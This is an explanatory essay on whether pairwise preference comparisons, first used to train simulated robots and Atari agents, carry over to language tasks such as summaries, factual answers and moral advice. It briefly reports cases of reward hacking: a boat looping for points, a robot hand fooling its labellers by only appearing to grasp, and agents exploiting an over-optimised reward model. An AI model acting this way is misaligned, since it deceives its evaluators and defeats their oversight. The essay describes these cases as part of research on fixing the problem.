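# Do pairwise preference comparisons extend from robots and games to language tasks?

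## How did comparisons teach robots and games, and why was language the open case?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. A reward function computes the reward. In the field's best-known successes, a programmer could write this function in a few lines because the goal was a high score in a video game or a win at Go.

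Many goals are too complex to define in a few lines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A clean table would have to be defined in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the goal. Dario Amodei, a co-author and then a researcher at OpenAI, described such a case in a July 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. In a boat-racing game where points came from targets along the course, the trained boat found a small lagoon full of targets and looped around in it, never finishing the race.

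In the 2017 paper, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward function from people. A person looks at two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. The researchers tested this on simulated robots and Atari video games. It was an open question whether the method would also work for text, where a person would have to choose between two summaries or two replies.

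### From two clips to a trained policy

People could already teach a system by demonstrating a task for it to copy, or by watching it and giving the reward directly. But nobody can demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human one, and giving the reward directly takes too much time when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. It also had to work with non-experts and need only a small fraction of the feedback that direct reward requires.

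Their loop starts with an untrained policy, which moves at random. A program cuts clips of one to two seconds from its behaviour and shows two of them side by side to a labeller, the person who judges them. Each clip is an attempt, which is one output a system produces for a task, and the labeller's verdict on the pair is a comparison. (A rating is a verdict on a single attempt, on a scale such as 1 to 7.) The labeller can choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie, or say that it is impossible to tell. The database records a choice with full weight on the preferred clip and a tie with half the weight on each. Pairs that the labeller could not compare are left out. The two clips usually begin in different situations, so the labeller may have to compare a robot that is already running with one that has just fallen over.

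The researchers then fit the reward model, a second neural network, to the stored comparisons. It takes in what the agent observed and did at one moment and puts out a score for that moment. Nobody supplies it with correct scores to copy. It has only choices between pairs, so some assumption must connect scores to choices, and Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under this model, the chance that a labeller prefers one clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips and $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ for the score of observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at time $t$. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first clip is then

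$$\hat{P}\left[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2\right] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Suppose the scores add up to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, the chance that a person prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. On both scales the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers rescaled the clip scores before using them.

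To find good scores, they minimised a loss over the database $D$. For each stored pair, let $p$ be the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first clip, and let $m$ be the weight that the labeller's answer put on that clip: 1 for a choice of the first clip, 0 for a choice of the second, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is then

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{D} \Big( m \log p + (1 - m) \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

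In the example, a labeller who picks the first clip adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. One who picks the second adds −log 0.27, about 1.31. Choices that the reward model failed to predict therefore add more to the loss and change its scores more. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however far apart the scores are.

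An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise the predicted score. While the policy trains, labellers compare new clips of its behaviour and the reward model learns from their answers. To make good use of the labellers' time, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked labellers about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method was rough, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

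### What the labellers were judging

To test the method, the researchers took eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, and hid the rewards from the agent. They covered the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the signal that ends an episode when a robot falls or a player dies, because an agent could infer part of the goal from it. After training, they measured the policy's performance using the hidden reward. They compared the results with those of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward, and with those of an agent trained on comparisons from a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

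Most of the human labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds over an average pair, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* contains their instructions, which are more specific than the word "preferences" suggests. Labellers had to "select the one in which better things happen", and a guide explained what counted as better in each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the centre of the body should move to the right, and labellers used its height to decide near-ties. In the game Qbert, changing the colour of blocks is good and jumping off the side is very bad. The Atari labellers also had to play the game for five minutes before comparing any pairs.

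The labellers were therefore applying a goal they had been given, and nobody asked which clip they liked. Public descriptions of the method also define the choice by a goal. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the person decides which of two clips is "closest to fulfilling its goal", in that case a backflip. In DeepMind's account by Leike, Martic and Legg, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), the person selects the clip that "best shows steps towards fulfilling the desired goal". A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added human demonstrations to the comparisons and again defined the preferred clip as the one closer to the intended goal. All three definitions depend on the labeller knowing the goal before the comparison starts.

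### Results on robots and games

With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it rewards behaviour that usually precedes success as well as success itself. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones. The instructions had told people to prefer a robot that stands upright, which helped the robot learn to walk.

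The Atari games were harder. Here people gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied a good deal:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with synthetic comparisons got near that level, more slowly.
- On Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it, though they improved substantially.
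- On Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score. An agent that steers at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it hardly ever earns a point, whereas labellers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

On most games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. The researchers suggested several possible reasons for any shortfall, including mistakes by contractors and disagreement between those who labelled the same run.

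The clearest failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to evaluate. Synthetic comparisons did work on Qbert, so the problem was probably the human judging rather than the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues went further, writing that the method "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout. That is hard to reconcile with the synthetic runs on Breakout, which reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

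Small differences in these results deserve little weight because each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the authors gave the comparisons on two of the robot tasks because time was short.

The experiments that matter most for the question about language had no hidden reward to recover. The researchers trained a simulated robot, Hopper, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI reported that its researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the result was much less elegant. They used 800 comparisons to train another robot, Half-Cheetah, to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro car learned to stay level with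 the other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence for these three behaviours is weaker than for the standard tasks, because the researchers did the labelling themselves and readers can check the results only by watching the videos.

Cost was hardly an obstacle to collecting comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. People saw less than 1% of what the agent did.

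### Why comparisons, why clips, and why keep asking

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. They used synthetic comparisons so that human error would not affect the results.

One test collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless, repetitive rallies. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to score situations that no labeller has judged. Some of those scores are too high, and training steers the policy towards those situations. Later work calls the general problem over-optimisation, in which training too hard on a reward model raises its score while real quality falls. The 2017 remedy was to keep collecting comparisons throughout training, so that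 labellers could correct the reward model as the policy reached new situations.

In another test, run only on the robot tasks, the researchers replaced the clips with single frames. Performance dropped sharply, and they would have needed many more comparisons to match the earlier results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Labellers needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, which limited how short the clips could usefully be. In the published conference version, Christiano and colleagues noted that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any labelling time. On Atari, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

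Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons instead of ratings mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They had noticed this in practice and gave no figures for it. In a separate test, they trained the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip, as if a perfect rater had supplied it. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because rewards there vary greatly in size and are hard to predict, while a comparison needs only the order. On Atari, they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removes that difficulty, and neither form of feedback was consistently better.

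This experiment tested comparisons against perfect scores, with no human rater involved. It shows that a reward model can learn more easily from comparisons than from scores, but it doesn't show whether a person's ratings are noisier than the same person's comparisons.

### Why language came next

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Amodei said that chess and Go demand very complicated behaviour, but a short script can check who has won. Most of what people do in real life is different, he said, such as carrying on a conversation or being an effective personal assistant. The assistant has to schedule things and make a person's life easier without, say, passing private information to that person's boss. A programmer who tried to write down everything that makes a dialogue good would need a very long time and would probably make an error, and a simple version would leave out most of what matters.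 *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's summary of a talk with him from the same week, makes the more general point that people sometimes know what a good solution would be but not how to code it as a reward function.

Conversation therefore fitted the description of the problem very well. This does not mean Amodei claimed the method would solve it, and he did not propose an experiment on text in the interview. He called the work one little bit of progress on one safety problem, said that "it has to scale", and mentioned the danger of AI systems tricking the people who judge them. He expected OpenAI to do a lot more of this kind of work. He had been a little more concrete in June, in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). He said there that the results so far covered only very simple environments, but that the method could be useful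 for tasks where the reward is hard to quantify, including writing, tech support, driving and organising events.

Language also came up in 2017 as a way of giving feedback, which is a separate idea from training a system to write. Amodei told The Register that a person might convey more in less time by using words, or by pointing at the part of the screen that shows good behaviour. Leike and colleagues also suggested exploring a natural-language interface for feedback. By late 2018 OpenAI's safety team was pursuing both feedback in language and training systems to write. In an interview published as *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on that team, told the backflip story and then said that the next step was to "apply real, natural language to that", meaning agents that speak in natural language and perhaps take feedback in it too.

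Researchers had already studied preference learning for language. Christiano and colleagues cited a 2012 paper by Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami on preference learning for dialogue control as earlier work. But the robot and Atari results did not show whether the method would work at the scale of deep learning when the attempts being compared were texts.

The 2017 results themselves gave good reasons to doubt that comparisons would extend to language. The robots and games had a hidden reward, so the researchers could measure how close each policy came to the goal. A conversation has no such reward, so one set of human judgements can only be checked against another. Researchers also can't use a synthetic labeller, because it needs that reward to choose between options. On Qbert, the synthetic labeller helped to separate a failure of judging from a failure of learning. With text, researchers couldn't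 tell which of the two had caused a bad result.

Labellers are also less able to judge two long answers on an unfamiliar subject than two video clips of a backflip. A contractor could learn what counts as good play in Pong from one line of instructions and then judge a pair of clips in a few seconds. OpenAI warned that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like. Even in simulation, a robot hand fooled its labellers by only appearing to grasp an object.

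A more practical difficulty was that a labeller has almost no basis for choosing between two random strings of letters, which is what an untrained language model would produce. An untrained robot also moves at random, but a labeller can still choose between two of its movements because one may have carried it slightly to the right. The first OpenAI experiments on text, *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, avoided this difficulty with text by starting from a language model that had already learned to write, and used the comparisons to change how it wrote.

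## What must a language task have in common with judging two backflips?

The backflip labeller had to decide which of two clips came closer to the goal. Nothing in that question is specific to robots. Someone could ask it about two summaries or two letters. Whether the answers would teach a system anything depends on six conditions:

- People recognise success when they see it but can't write a program that measures it.
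- Judging an attempt is easier than producing a good one.
- Both attempts answer the same request.
- Attempts differ by degree, so one can be better than another even if neither succeeds.
- What makes an attempt good or bad is visible in the attempt.
- The judgements form a roughly consistent order.

Some of these conditions appear explicitly in the literature. OpenAI called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and later work from DeepMind explicitly assumes that judging is easier than doing. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a consistent order because it gives each attempt a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limitations, since real judgements are sometimes circular. The conditions about a shared request, differences of degree and visibility are inferences from how the experiments were designed and where they had problems.

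It also matters that no one can write a program to measure success. If someone could, comparisons might still work, but there would be little reason to pay people for them.

### What "closer" means

In an earlier version of the method, "closer" referred to an actual distance. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind, meaning one particular way of behaving. The system shows the judge two short runs that start from the same state, and the judge picks the one more similar to what the target policy would have done from there.

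To compute the distance between two runs, the researchers took the difference between the two states and the difference between the two actions at each moment, and added these up over the whole run. The distance $d(\xi)$ of a run $\xi$ from the target is its average distance from the runs that the target policy would produce. The chance that the person prefers run $\xi_1$ to run $\xi_2$ is then

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_2) - d(\xi_1)}{\sigma}\right)$$

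where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets how noisy the judgements are. With $\sigma = 1$, the value in their experiments, a run at distance 3 beats a run at distance 4 in 84% of cases. A run at distance 3 beats one at distance 3.1 in only 54%, which is almost a coin toss. Distances of 30 and 31 give 84% again. A comparison therefore shows which attempt is closer to the goal, but it gives no sign of whether either is close.

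Wilson and colleagues tried this on four control problems, including balancing a bicycle and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The system learned the target policy on all four. However, the judge was a program that knew the target and computed the distances with the same formula. The results therefore show that comparisons can carry enough information to find a target, but not that people judge this way. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would work with real human feedback or on complex tasks.

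Most writing tasks have no single target. Two good thank-you letters may have hardly a word in common, and a sentence that differs from a correct answer only by the word "not" is wrong despite its nearly identical wording. Christiano and colleagues dropped the target policy and assumed only that some reward function underlies the judgements. "Closer to the goal" then means "higher in score", and very different attempts can score highly. Language tasks need this looser meaning. It also makes the labeller's job harder, because the labeller has to know what counts as good without a model answer for comparison.

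### Is judging really easier than doing?

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base their research programme on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn what its user intends, and the second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They leave "easier" fairly open, so it could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. If the second assumption holds, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves; otherwise, a labeller who can judge the task could just as well demonstrate it.

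They support the assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. On a map of points joined by roads, finding a round trip that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time in the worst case with known methods. Checking a proposed trip is quick, because one only has to follow it and tick off the points. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. In the analogy, the system proposes a solution and the person checks it.

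The analogy is weaker for language than it looks. It depends on a fixed test with a yes-or-no answer, and Leike and colleagues simplify the person's judgement to such a test. Tasks that have one need human comparisons least, because a program could apply the test. Nobody has such a test for a good novel. Leike and colleagues' example of a research paper is closer to the problem. Writing an excellent paper takes expertise and hard work, while reviewers routinely assess papers in much less time. But reviewers are experts in the field, whereas the contractors who judged the robot clips had only a sentence or two of explanation.

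Leike and colleagues note that judging an answer is no easier than producing one when there are very few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions. Someone who can tell that "yes" is right already knows the answer. This exception matters a great deal for text, but they add that it disappears once the user also wants an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to come up with.

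They also list tasks that people can't evaluate without help. Some are too technical, such as machine code, and others too complex, such as a folded protein. Some have effects that appear only later, like a new gene in an ecosystem. A fantasy novel is hard to evaluate because the user would have to read all of it before giving a single judgement. They propose first training assistants on narrower tasks, such as summarising the plot or checking the spelling, and then having those assistants help the user judge the novel. The ease of judging a text therefore depends on its length, subject and reader, which hardly matter with a backflip.

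### Clips and texts side by side

Two clips usually begin in different situations. Christiano and colleagues could not reset the system to any state they liked, and they acknowledged that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. They told labellers to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so extra lives did not matter and a clip that began after the player's death counted as average play. Text avoids this difficulty because a language model can write any number of replies to the same prompt, so a labeller's choice reflects the replies and not the starting position. In *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, labellers chose the best of four continuations of one passage, which also meant they read the passage only once for four attempts. In this respect, text is closer than the robot clips to the design of Wilson and colleagues.

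The reward models for clips and for text also produce scores differently. The one for clips scores every moment, and a clip's score is the sum. An Atari clip had 25 such moments and a robot clip between 15 and 60. In the OpenAI experiments on text, the reward model read the prompt and the whole reply and gave one score. That score can reflect a contradiction between the first and last sentences of a reply, which a sum of separately scored moments can't. But a paragraph with nine good sentences and one false one also gets a single number, which doesn't show which sentence is false. Leike and colleagues call the general difficulty credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a result. They consider it a strength of the method that the learning algorithm, not the person, has to solve this problem. But an algorithm that receives one number per text has less to work with than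 one that receives a number at every step.

Labellers also have to weigh one consideration against another. In the robot task Reacher, an arm has to stay near a red dot. The instructions ranked an arm that stayed at a middling distance throughout above one that was near for a while and then far away, so labellers knew how to weigh one moment against another. In the OpenAI experiments, the instructions were to look for summaries that were accurate, useful and made sense on their own, but labellers had to decide for themselves how to weigh these qualities.

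A language model also starts preference training able to produce readable text, whereas a robot starts with random movement. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-2, already trained on a large collection of web text, and for the story task they trained it further on books before any labeller saw its output.

Two attempts can be easy to follow but too alike to compare. Wilson and colleagues found that pairs chosen at random on the car problem were often nearly identical, and that it took more than 500 of them to match 50 well-chosen ones. On the bicycle problem, both attempts could be hopeless. From most positions the bicycle goes into a spiral that no rider could correct, so good and bad policies look the same. The researchers therefore started every run close to balance. Pairs of texts can fail in both ways. Two replies from one model may differ by only a few words, or the question may be so far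 beyond the model that both replies are worthless. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* reports significant disagreement even among people who understood the task in the same way, especially over similar outputs. When two of that paper's researchers each chose the happiest of four continuations, they agreed 62% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

The largest difference is in what a labeller can see. A backflip happens on the screen, and contractors were told to judge only what they saw. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from the reward because a viewer can't see the forces. Truth can't be dropped from the judgement of a factual answer in the same way, even though it depends on facts that aren't on the screen, and in later experiments labellers had no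 means of noticing some errors. Wilson and colleagues considered it an advantage of physical behaviour that the judge doesn't need to share a language with the system, whereas a labeller has to understand a text to judge it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley–Terry reward models are suitable only for qualities that matter everywhere and show on the surface, such as style, politeness and detail. A label records which attempt won but not which quality decided the choice, so the model has to infer the reason from patterns across many similar examples. The paper's conclusion may be too strict as a general rule, but it explains why happy endings are an easier first task than correct ones.

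### Scores for different prompts have no common scale

The shared prompt makes each comparison cleaner, but if labellers only compare replies to the same prompt, their answers don't show how replies to different prompts compare.

Take two prompts, one asking for a thank-you note and one asking why there are tides, with two replies to each. Here are two sets of scores that a reward model might give them:

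| Prompt | Reply | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | A | 2 | 2 |
| Thank-you note | B | 1 | 1 |
| Tides | C | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Tides | D | −0.5 | 9.5 |

In both sets of scores, A leads B by 1 and C leads D by 2, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is 73%, and the chance that they prefer C to D is 88%. The two sets therefore give the same predictions for every comparison that labellers could be asked to make, and have the same training loss. But A scores highest of the four replies in the first set, while in the second it scores far below even D, the worse reply about tides. Further comparisons within the two prompts cannot show which set is right.

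In symbols, let $r(x, y)$ be the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt. Adding it to both scores changes nothing:

$$\big(r(x, y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. The OpenAI researchers rescaled their text scores to average zero over all prompts. This sets one constant for the whole collection, but the scores for one prompt can still shift relative to those for another.

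This problem was much milder for the robot clips. Labellers compared clips from different situations, which made scores comparable across those situations and left only one constant undetermined for the whole task.

In principle, the constants are harmless when training a policy. The policy answers one prompt at a time, and training favours one reply over another based only on the difference between their scores. Some methods therefore use scores only within a single task. The algorithm in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software engineering agents, turns comparisons between attempts at a task into scores for that task alone. It re-centres the scores at every step because later stages use only their relative values.

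The constants do matter when someone picks the best replies out of a large pool, for example to build a training set. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this on 378 prompts with four replies each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models were each used to select the top 30% of the pool. The selected replies averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each reply's score the average score of other replies to the same prompt leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but it lowered the average rating of the selected replies for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

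The raw scores had therefore contained some information about how prompts compare, even though comparisons don't supply it. The two largest falls were in models trained on pairwise preferences. Perhaps the information comes from using one network for all prompts, so that features of a good reply to one prompt raise the score of a similar reply to another, though the training objective doesn't guarantee this.

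In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without the average human rating for each prompt. At the larger of two sizes, the model trained without the averages correctly ranked 76.1% of pairs of replies to the same prompt, against 75.3% for the model trained with them. But the model trained with the averages, which needed ratings to learn how prompts compare, selected replies rated about 0.12 points higher.

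The same information is missing even for a single prompt. If both replies are dangerous nonsense, the labeller can still pick the less bad one, and the record looks the same as it would for a choice between two excellent replies.

### Six tasks against the conditions

The table applies the conditions to the backflip and five language tasks. The entries are judgements based on the points above, not measurements.

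| Task | Recognisable, but hard to program | Easier to judge than to do | Same request | Differs by degree | Visible in the attempt | Consistent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | Yes | Yes | Same goal, different starting states | Yes | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| Happy story continuation | Yes | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Summary | Yes | Yes, after reading the source | Yes | Yes | Only beside the source | Weaker, as criteria compete |
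| Factual answer | Often easy to program if the answer is known | Not for a bare answer | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes, among people who know |
| Proof | By experts; a program can check a formal proof | Yes, for experts | Yes | Only as progress | Yes, to experts | Yes on validity, less on partial work |
| Moral advice | No agreed standard of success | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly, as effects come later | Doubtful between people |

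Of the language tasks, writing a happy continuation is the most like the backflip. Labellers had to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood that the events imply, all of which are in the text. Most people could write a cheerful sentence themselves, so judging saves little work, but the continuations were only about a sentence long and quick to read.

Summarization fits less well. A labeller can check a summary only by reading the original, and a hurried labeller may not. A summary can also be good in more than one way. *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* points out that a person may see clearly whether a summary is accurate, is grammatical, or covers the important topics, and still have trouble choosing between summaries that each fail at something different. Two careful people can weigh those failings differently, and so may the same person on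 different days.

Pairwise comparison is least suited to bare factual answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Sydney in one attempt and Melbourne in another. Sydney isn't a better answer just because it is closer to Canberra. A labeller who doesn't know the capital will choose the reply that sounds more confident or familiar. Asking the model for an explanation or a source helps, as Leike and colleagues suggest for yes-or-no questions, because it gives the labeller something to check.

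The evidence for judging a proof is on the page, and following a proof is usually easier than finding one. Comparing flawed proofs is harder, because one false step can make a proof invalid, and a nearly complete proof may contain a gap that nobody can close. An expert can still prefer the nearly complete proof to nonsense, which gives credit for partial progress. Such credit helped in the driving game Enduro, but whether it helps with proofs depends on whether the partial progress can lead to a valid proof, which a contractor without mathematical training can't tell.

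Moral advice suits pairwise comparison in some ways, because no program can score it and people readily prefer one piece of advice to another. But the robot labellers had clear instructions about the goal. To write an equally clear instruction for advice about, say, whether to report a friend's crime, somebody would first have to decide what good advice is. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside whose preferences a system should follow and how to trade off different people's preferences. Labellers comparing moral advice can't avoid those questions, because their choices already depend on the answers.

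## Which language tasks have no explicit correct answer?

Sorting the numbers 5, 2 and 9 in ascending order has one correct answer, which a few lines of code can verify. *RLVE* (2025), a paper on training language models with problems generated by programs, uses sorting as its example. One program produces the lists, making them longer for harder problems, and another, called the verifier, checks the answers.

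Sorting is a verifiable task because a program can mark an answer right or wrong. Writing a eulogy is a judgement-only task, meaning that someone has to judge whether the result is good. Verifiable tasks need neither labellers nor a reward model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets out the simplest scheme, in which an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the correct answer and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is best suited to mathematics and programming.

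*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, calls a task verifiable only if the marking program is almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions. As a rough check, two experts who each write a marking program from the task description should produce programs that accept the same answers. The guide gives "make this game more fun" as an example of a task to reject. One expert might count the minutes people keep playing and another might count how often they laugh, and the two programs would pass different games.

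A verifiable task can still have many correct answers. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that programs with different variable names, layouts and even methods can all meet the same specification, and a set of tests will accept all of them. A task is therefore judgement-only when it has no test that separates good answers from bad ones, not simply when it has more than one good answer.

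Much of what people ask language models to do has no explicit correct answer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to early OpenAI models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%. Public datasets of the time favoured classification and question answering because automatic measures can score them easily. The percentages describe OpenAI's customers at that time and have probably changed since.

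### Four reasons for a missing answer key

A task can lack an answer key for at least four reasons, and more information or a better-qualified judge helps with only some of them. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines non-verifiable tasks as those with subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity, but this definition covers only some of the tasks without an answer key.

Sometimes many answers are equally acceptable. One sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. The seal might rescue the bear's hat from the waves in one reply and mistake the sleeping bear for a rock in another. A reader may like one better, but neither is wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case among real prompts, in which a user wanted a recipe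 for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". One reply put the beans in a "mumbling pot" and the other set the scene in a "kitchen-bramble", and labellers disagreed about which was better.

The difficulty in judging a summary is usually a trade-off between criteria. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a young man who wants tips for his first ever date. He met the girl a few days earlier, they are going to cycle to the beach, and he is nervous. One model's summary mentions that he met her a few days ago but not that this is his first date. Another model's summary includes the first date, the cycling and the nerves, but leaves out the girl. Summaries had to stay under 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could not include everything in a long post. Which summary is better depends on which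 omission matters more. The researchers' general criterion, how faithfully the summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, narrows the choice but does not settle it.

In other cases a correct answer exists, but the judge can't check it. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues list asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo *n*. A generator is a number whose powers include every member of the group. Modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 counts, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 3 is a generator. One reply recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. A correct reply might suggest finding the prime factors of the group's size and using them to test candidates one by one. A mathematician would see the difference, but most other people would find both replies equally technical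 and might favor the sieve because it is famous.

Finally, the answer may depend on contested values. Another real prompt was "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One reply said that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train or correct a pet, and the other listed some ways to do it. Two labellers who know all the same facts, including whether hitting a dog changes its behaviour, may still disagree about whether it is acceptable to hurt an animal to train it, because evidence can't settle that question. Similarly, in political advice, people who accept an economist's estimate of how much an inheritance tax would raise may still disagree about whether the tax is fair.

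Many prompts lack an explicit correct answer for more than one of these reasons. Someone who asks whether to have a risky operation needs an expert's estimate of the odds, but only they can decide how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

### Sorting tasks by what would settle them

Majumdar offers a mathematical version of this kind of sorting. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the output that the model should produce. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures in bits how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and $H(Y \mid X)$ measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The "reliability ceiling" is the share of uncertainty that the prompt removes:

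$$R^* = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Suppose that four outputs are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and that the prompt rules out two of them. One bit remains, so the ceiling is 0.5. The missing half can have two sources:

$$1 - R^* = \delta_r + \delta_u$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the part that more information would remove, and $\delta_u$ is the part that no information can remove because it depends on taste or other subjective factors. If a user asks what time it is in London when it is 3 pm where they are, the model needs only the user's location, which it can get by asking one question.

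Majumdar sorts tasks into three classes by this gap. Arithmetic, formal proofs and code with a complete specification have no gap, so they are fully verifiable. Factual questions, code with a vague specification and medical diagnosis are "ideally verifiable", because retrieving documents, asking for clarification or running more tests could in principle close the gap. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable, because some of the gap would remain whatever the model knew.

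The scheme separates missing information from matters of taste and value, but it largely leaves out the person judging. A biopsy might reveal the correct diagnosis, but a contractor comparing two replies can't order one. The ceiling is also a poor guide to quality in creative work because it measures how predictable the intended text is, and being unpredictable doesn't make a story worse. For code, Majumdar avoids this problem by treating all programs that pass the tests as the same answer, which isn't possible for stories.

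As evidence, he compares public benchmarks on which the leading models have reached similar scores. The best scores are close to perfect on the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, although strict marking of the writing would produce the same pattern.

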